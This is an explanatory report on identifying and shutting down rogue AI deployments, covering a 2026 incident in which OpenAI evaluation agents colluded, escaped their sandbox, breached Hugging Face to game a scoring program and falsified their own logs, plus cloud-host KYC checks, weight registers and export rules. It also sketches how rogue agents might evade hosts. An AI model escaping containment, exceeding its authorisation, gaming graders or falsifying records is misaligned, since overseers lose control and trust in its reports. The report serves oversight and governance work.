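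80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a simulated attack that provided part of the evidence. A tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil Claude and trying to work out how to launch a rogue deployment undetected. A skilled person who knows how the company works may be a better or worse attacker than the model, so the exercise is better evidence about the defences than about any agent's ability.

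METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Readers therefore can't tell whose controls were weakest. The finding is also becoming out of date, and METR planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR's definition of a rogue deployment depends on whether a human knew about it or permitted it, so it is awkward to check by machine. A scheduling log shows which account started a job, but if staff let agents start jobs under their own accounts, approved and rogue jobs can look identical in the log. To tell them apart, the company would need a record of a named person approving a particular job, with its purpose and limits, stored where agents can't write. For example, a researcher might approve an agent's request for eight GPUs for six hours to test a new model.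 That approval would not cover a ninth GPU. If the agent used the eight GPUs for something else, the job would still appear to match the approval, and the company would have to examine what the job was doing.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running with approval, because OpenAI had started them to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

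Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring program worked so that they could trick it, and less to steal the answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task but joined anyway.

Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts and left much of the reading to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, but METR says the removals did not affect its important conclusions except where noted.

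The published accounts indicate that the agents' inference ran on OpenAI's computers. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which places the evaluation on OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI (2026) described the models spending "a substantial amount of inference compute" inside its test environment to find a way out. OpenAI's later technical report adds that on 25 July the company stopped all inference by the main model involved, which suggests that the model was running on servers OpenAI controlled. It is fairly safe to infer that these servers were approved, since OpenAI had launched the evaluation.

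The agents' commands ran first in OpenAI's test environment, then on a machine that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal, and finally on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. Anyone who searched those 41 machines for a rogue inference server would probably have found nothing, because the weights had stayed at OpenAI, where the model was running.

If every OpenAI inference server had held a deployment identity, the servers running these agents could have presented valid credentials throughout the attack, because a deployment identity does not show what the model does with its access.

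OpenAI had authorised the agents to attack test targets in isolation, not to attack another company. A record of that permission would have helped only someone who compared it with the agents' actual connections. OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards it uses in its public products, and concluded in its report that they would have identified the activity as unsafe. A more detailed credential, stating which safeguards were on, might have helped, because OpenAI's network could then have refused outside connections to any server without them. However, the test environment was already supposed to block direct internet access, and the agents got past that restriction through a flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages. A credential-based rule would have needed an enforcement point without such a flaw.

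### How the two companies found each other

OpenAI had several warnings, but it took the company until 20 July to connect them with Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool alerted OpenAI to network scanning. Staff traced it to the evaluation and let the run continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that someone had gained administrator control of the package service, and took it offline. |
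| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its security evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in publicly. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate the evaluation. |
| 20 July | The two companies compared evidence and concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. |

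They made the connection through credentials, without having to identify the model from its behaviour. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the internet name of OpenAI's package service.

A record linking every outgoing connection to the evaluation run that produced it might have let OpenAI make the match on 17 July, when it was asking about its own data. Marking the agents' outgoing requests with OpenAI's name would have been less reliable, because the agents sent much of their traffic through other people's machines and could have removed the mark on the way.

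### Attacks on the records themselves

The agents also interfered with the kinds of evidence an identity scheme relies on. On 13 July, they obtained the signing key for administrator credentials on OpenAI's package service, which then accepted credentials they had made themselves. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the leftover key material and regained administrator access. Short-lived certificates do not protect against someone who holds the issuer's key, because that person can make a new certificate whenever the last one expires. The operator has to replace the key and reject everything signed with the old one.

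In another attempt, an agent got the package service to store the agent's own software under the name of a trusted container image. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine ran it. The checks used in model signing would have been most useful in this part of the incident. A machine that requested the image by its digest, as in Kliukovkin's proposal for model files, would have rejected the substitute because its contents did not match the digest.

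METR found that the agents had also tampered with their own activity records. At least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries about the commands an agent had run. The false entries METR noticed were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to mislead the scoring program, not human investigators. METR could not rule out that it had missed more careful falsifications. A developer that wants to use logs to check whether an agent stayed within its permission should therefore collect them on a system the agent can't reach.

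OpenAI also had some difficulty accounting for its own deployments. By 23 July, staff had reported that all jobs using the family of research models had been shut down. OpenAI then found another saved version from the same family handling a small amount of traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. If the company had required every job to enrol before loading those weights, a search of the register should have found the remaining job on the first day. This modest use of deployment identity would have made the clean-up quicker and more certain, though it would not have prevented the break-in.

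The agents did not need to host their own weights for any of this. Sourbut, writing on 9 October 2026, still described full escape as hypothetical. In the replication experiments, copies ran on second machines because researchers set up the test. OpenAI could stop its research model by switching off inference on its own servers, but that would not have stopped a copy running on someone else's machine.

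## Legal and administrative evidence on checks by cloud hosts

If a rogue copy runs on a rented machine, the cloud company that owns the machine can switch it off. But the company first has to notice the copy, usually without reading its customers' files.

### What a host knows about its customers

Cloud hosts collect a lot of information to bill customers, maintain their machines and prevent fraud. Heim, Fist and colleagues (*Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024) used privacy policies and conversations with large and small providers to work out how much of it could support AI regulation.

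| Information | Examples | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Name, billing address, card details, internet address, time of access | Much of it |
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Hardly at all |
| The whole cluster | Power use, traffic between machines | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| One machine | How busy its chips and memory are | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
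| The workload itself | Code and data | Hosts normally can't inspect it |

A cloud host's most reliable information is how much computing a customer used. The host can be sure that a customer used eight GPUs for thirty days, but the bill would be the same whether they ran a stolen model or a lawful chatbot. The customer's name would be more helpful for telling the two apart, but it is much easier to fake than the usage.

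Heim and colleagues propose four roles for hosts. As securers, they would protect customers' models from theft. As record keepers, they would store information that lets investigators trace an incident to a person or company. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether those customers' computing matches what they have declared. As enforcers, they would cut off customers who break the rules. Banks already do similar work against money laundering, and airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to carry some of them.

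Two of the paper's examples of enforcement apply directly to rogue replication: refusing to run an unlicensed model, and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. But Heim and colleagues judged that hosts could not yet act against a particular model without looking at customers' code or data. They could easily close an account, though, and already kept good records. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a rental record could have shown whose account paid for the Modal machine that OpenAI's agents used, but probably not that an AI was using it.

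### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues thought hosts could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference using information they already had. They expected in 2024 that training a frontier model would keep tens of thousands of chips almost constantly busy, with regular traffic patterns between them and little contact with the internet. An inference server has to exchange data with its users, and its load usually rises and falls with demand.

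The experimental evidence came from much smaller systems. Classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs in the MIT Supercloud Dataset distinguished ten AI model architectures with 95% accuracy. Researchers who classified other kinds of heavy computing reported similar accuracy, in some cases from power use alone. Heim and colleagues warned against expecting the same results in a commercial data centre, because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on only a few hardware set-ups. An error rate of 5% might also be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. A customer could also disguise a job, for instance by splitting it into smaller ones.

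Two years later, in August 2026, Barnett described early work on monitoring AI chips that was still limited to prototypes and demonstrations. Barnett wants monitoring that governments could rely on against hostile states, which is a much higher standard than a cloud host needs for ordinary customers.

For detecting rogue replication, a bigger problem than accuracy is that even a perfect classifier would label a rogue copy as inference, along with every lawful chatbot on the same cloud. Heim and colleagues also designed their process for the largest customers and deliberately ignored the vast majority of jobs. A rogue copy that needs only a few GPUs would be among them.

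Customers' declarations could make the method more useful. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts ask large customers what they plan to run and then check whether the hardware's behaviour fits the answer. Suppose a university tells its host that it rents GPUs for weather simulations, and an intruder starts GLM-5.2 on one of the GPUs. The host could notice the change without reading any files and ask the university about it. If the university already served language models on that machine, the host would see no mismatch.

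### Know-your-customer checks for rented chips

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) advised the US Commerce Department on how to control foreign access to American computing power. IaaS means renting computers over the internet. They argue that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Once a government approves a chip's export, it has little say over who uses the chip, whereas a host can identify its customers, measure their usage and cut them off at any time.

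Heim and Egan recommend know-your-customer (KYC) checks on customers whose use of AI chips exceeds a threshold. Hosts would verify these customers' identities, watch for fraud and refuse companies on the US government's restricted list. For smaller customers, hosts would report only regional totals every six months. To catch a customer who splits a big job among several hosts, they suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that would let hosts find the large customers they have in common without revealing the rest.

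They supported the US government's threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training one model as a starting point. An H100 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight running at full speed would need about 400 years to reach the threshold, so a small rogue server would never come near it. A threshold low enough to include that server would also include university laboratories and small companies, and much of the proposal's appeal is that it exempts them.

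A KYC check also differs from a permission check because it establishes who is renting the chips, not whether that customer may run a particular model on a particular machine. A company that passes the KYC check could still be running stolen weights, and a student could be running GLM-5.2 lawfully without having been identified.

A customer's name is therefore more useful for some kinds of unauthorised copy than for others. If the copy uses stolen weights on rented chips, the name may lead investigators to a suspect. If an intruder has hijacked someone's rented machine, as Palisade's agents did, the name is the victim's. A job inside the developer's own data centre has no outside customer to identify. An agent-only copy rents no AI chips, so the check would miss it.

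### A register of weights at the host

A host could address permission more directly by checking the model itself. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, proposed a check of this kind for another purpose. They wanted a public trust to license training data to AI developers, and needed to stop a developer from training a model on the trust's data, passing inspection and then deploying a different model. Their procedure has four steps:

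1. The trust verifies how the developer trained the model.
2. It sends a digest of the final weights to the developer's cloud host.
3. When the developer sets up its servers, the host computes the digest of the weights and compares the two.
4. If they differ, the host refuses to run the model and informs the trust, which starts regulatory action.

This is an easy case for a register because the host knows who the developer is, expects one particular model and learns its digest in advance. A host looking for rogue copies would have thousands of customers, most of whom had never told it which model to expect. Such a host could keep a list of forbidden digests, or a list of permitted digests that records which customers may use each one.

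| What a customer tries to run | List of forbidden digests | List of permitted digests |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of stolen weights | Refused, if the developer has supplied the digest | Refused |
| The same weights after quantisation | Allowed | Refused |
| The customer's own fine-tuned model | Allowed | Refused until somebody registers it |
| GLM-5.2, started by an intruder on a customer's machine | Allowed | Allowed, if that customer may run GLM-5.2 |

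A thief can get past the first list by changing a single byte. The second, a list of permitted models, is much harder to evade, but every lawful customer would have to register every new version of a model, including each quantised one. Somebody would also have to decide whether each new version came from a model the customer was allowed to modify. This seems manageable for a few companies that host one secret model, but not for a public cloud.

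Neither list works unless the host sees the weights. Many customers rent a bare machine and load their own files, so the host's software never handles the model. They can also keep the files encrypted until after the check, or run the model in a TEE that hides it from the host. The check would work better in a managed service, where the host's own program loads the model and can compute the digest while loading it. A TEE could also report the digest without revealing anything else. Heim and colleagues hoped that hosts would eventually offer such services, but said these needed more research and development.

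Reporting only a digest would protect the weights, but not all of the customer's privacy. Anyone can compute the digests of public models, so a host could work out which public model a law firm or hospital was using. Heim and colleagues played down such concerns because they were writing about a few large companies, whereas privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR mainly protect individuals. A register that covered small servers would include individuals too.

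Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their check fails when a developer owns its hardware, because no independent host is involved. If the trust had a copy of the weights, it could instead send secret questions to the developer's service and compare the probabilities of its answers with those of the original. Chan and colleagues see little the trust could do if only the developer had the final weights.

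### What US rules cover

The main US proposal on cloud customers, which a presidential order required the Commerce Department to make, dates from January 2024. It would have required American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks (Justia, 2024).

Industry groups objected to the proposed measures. The think tank ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but argued that they would be ineffective. The trade association i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) asked that hosts be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models when deciding what to report. That would spare hosts from inspecting private work, but a customer who had stolen a model could lie about it.

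The proposal is best treated as unfinished. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. By then President Trump had revoked the separate order that was the basis for the reports on AI training. The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) shows that in March 2026 the president extended the national emergency that is the legal basis for the identity checks. The extension did not bring the checks into force. Even if finalised, they would not cover an American shell company.

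Export controls have gone further. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, has been in force since 15 January. It lets exporters seek permission to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. An applicant must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and list any remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose parent companies are headquartered there. A laboratory in the United States must also test a sample of the chips before export.

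One licence condition comes close to regulating copies of a model. If the buyer rents the chips out, the applicant must confirm that neither the host nor its customers will pass on weights trained on those chips to anyone not disclosed in the licence, unless BIS agrees. But the condition doesn't require a digest or any other way to recognise those weights later, and it covers only models trained on the licensed chips.

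A broader rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. In 2009 and 2014, BIS had taken the view that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could therefore rent one in another country. BIS (2026) says the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions this way.

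Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure US export rules use. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 of these chips. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

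The rule would affect a rogue agent only by accident. A server with eight H200s has about 1% of the computing power set as the threshold, and an agent has no headquarters unless it uses a company as a front. The rule also removed an export category for AI model weights, created in January 2025, which the government had said in May 2025 it would not enforce. US export law has therefore moved further from regulating models towards regulating chips and customers.

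### Chip location, EU duties and China's filings

Chip makers could build in a way to verify where each chip is. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring this for restricted chips. Barnett recommends that the next generation of chips work only if their location is verified, with a mechanism that owners can't turn off. In August 2026 this was still a recommendation.

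Location checks would be most useful against smuggled chips in a hidden data centre, where a rogue population might otherwise run for years. They would not catch a stolen model on a properly rented GPU or an intruder's copy of GLM-5.2 in a university's server room, because in both cases the chip would be where its owner said it was.

The EU AI Act's main duties for the most powerful general-purpose models fall on their developers. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission about such models and protect them from theft. A developer could satisfy a regulator that it had done both without registering the individual servers that ran the model. Separate EU energy rules cover data centres. According to Heim and colleagues, those with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report figures such as power use and data traffic since 2024. These totals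 could help a government find large sites, but one rogue server would barely change them.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the internet regulator. Apps built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number. Users can then look up the service, but a dishonest operator could copy a genuine number. A rogue agent running a model only for its own use would not have to file, because it would not be offering a service to the public.

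| Measure | Status | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| US customer identification proposal | Proposed in January 2024 | Foreign customers |
| US licence terms for H200-class chips | In force since January 2026 | Remote customers and the type of chip |
| US remote-access rule | In force since November 2026 | Customers' headquarters and the data centre's capacity |
| Chip location checks | Proposed | An individual chip |
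| EU AI Act duties for powerful models | Applicable since August 2025 | A model and its developer |
| EU energy reporting | Reporting began in 2024 | A data centre |
| China's generative AI filings | In force since August 2023 | A public service and its provider |

None of these measures gives a running inference server its own identity or records who allowed it to run a model. A developer and its cloud partners could agree by contract on a system that does both, without waiting for a new law.

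### Whether hosts can shut rogue agents out

Researchers disagree about how much any of these checks would limit agents that rent computing power for themselves. Optimists focus on payment. They argue that even if an agent can steal money, it then has to pay a company that keeps records and can close its account. As the population of agents grows, it also needs more accounts and chips, each of which gives somebody another chance to notice.

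Sceptics reply that agents could find hosts with weak checks. Some GPU rental markets make only minimal identity checks, and METR thought shell companies could pass basic checks. Agents could also pay people to buy graphics cards in shops or to set up fake AI start-ups. If the United States and its allies tightened their rules, other countries might keep theirs loose to attract business.

Stricter checks could catch some shell companies. Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing "enhanced due diligence" from banking, in which an investigator finds out who ultimately owns a customer. A host could afford this for the few customers who can train a frontier model, but hardly for everyone who rents eight GPUs.

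Agents might not need a specialised data centre to run even a very large model, because several machines can each hold part of it and pass intermediate results along. If each token requires moving 32,768 one-byte numbers from one machine to the next, a connection of one gigabyte a second could carry about 30,000 tokens a second. Delays and idle chips would reduce that figure considerably, but agents could probably still build a usable system from ordinary rented machines.

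Private hardware is a bigger problem for checks by cloud hosts, because no host is involved. Barnett argues that if a catastrophically dangerous model escaped, governments would have to monitor even the small clusters that could run it, either by detecting forbidden uses or by verifying that chips run only approved models. The second option would extend a weight register from cloud hosts to privately owned chips. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult. If the model became public and could run on an unmonitored cluster, it could be effectively impossible to stop people from using it.

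Barnett also points out that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. The number of chips elsewhere is growing, and smuggled ones may leave no paperwork. For now, governments and hosts could still deny rogue agents most of the supply. Some sceptics accept this and doubt only that anyone could eliminate the last copies.

An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose agents run 100 hidden servers, and investigators have a 5% chance of finding each one in any month. The investigators are more than 99% likely to find at least one in the first month. But if finding one server doesn't help them find the others, about 54 will still be running after a year, even if the agents never replace any.

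The result changes if one discovery leads to others. If 40 of the servers used the same payment account or shell company, a host that found one of them could close all 40 the same day. KYC records could therefore help contain a rogue population even if every agent had passed the original check. Agents could respond by giving each server a separate identity and source of money, but they would then have to create and maintain 100 convincing customer identities.
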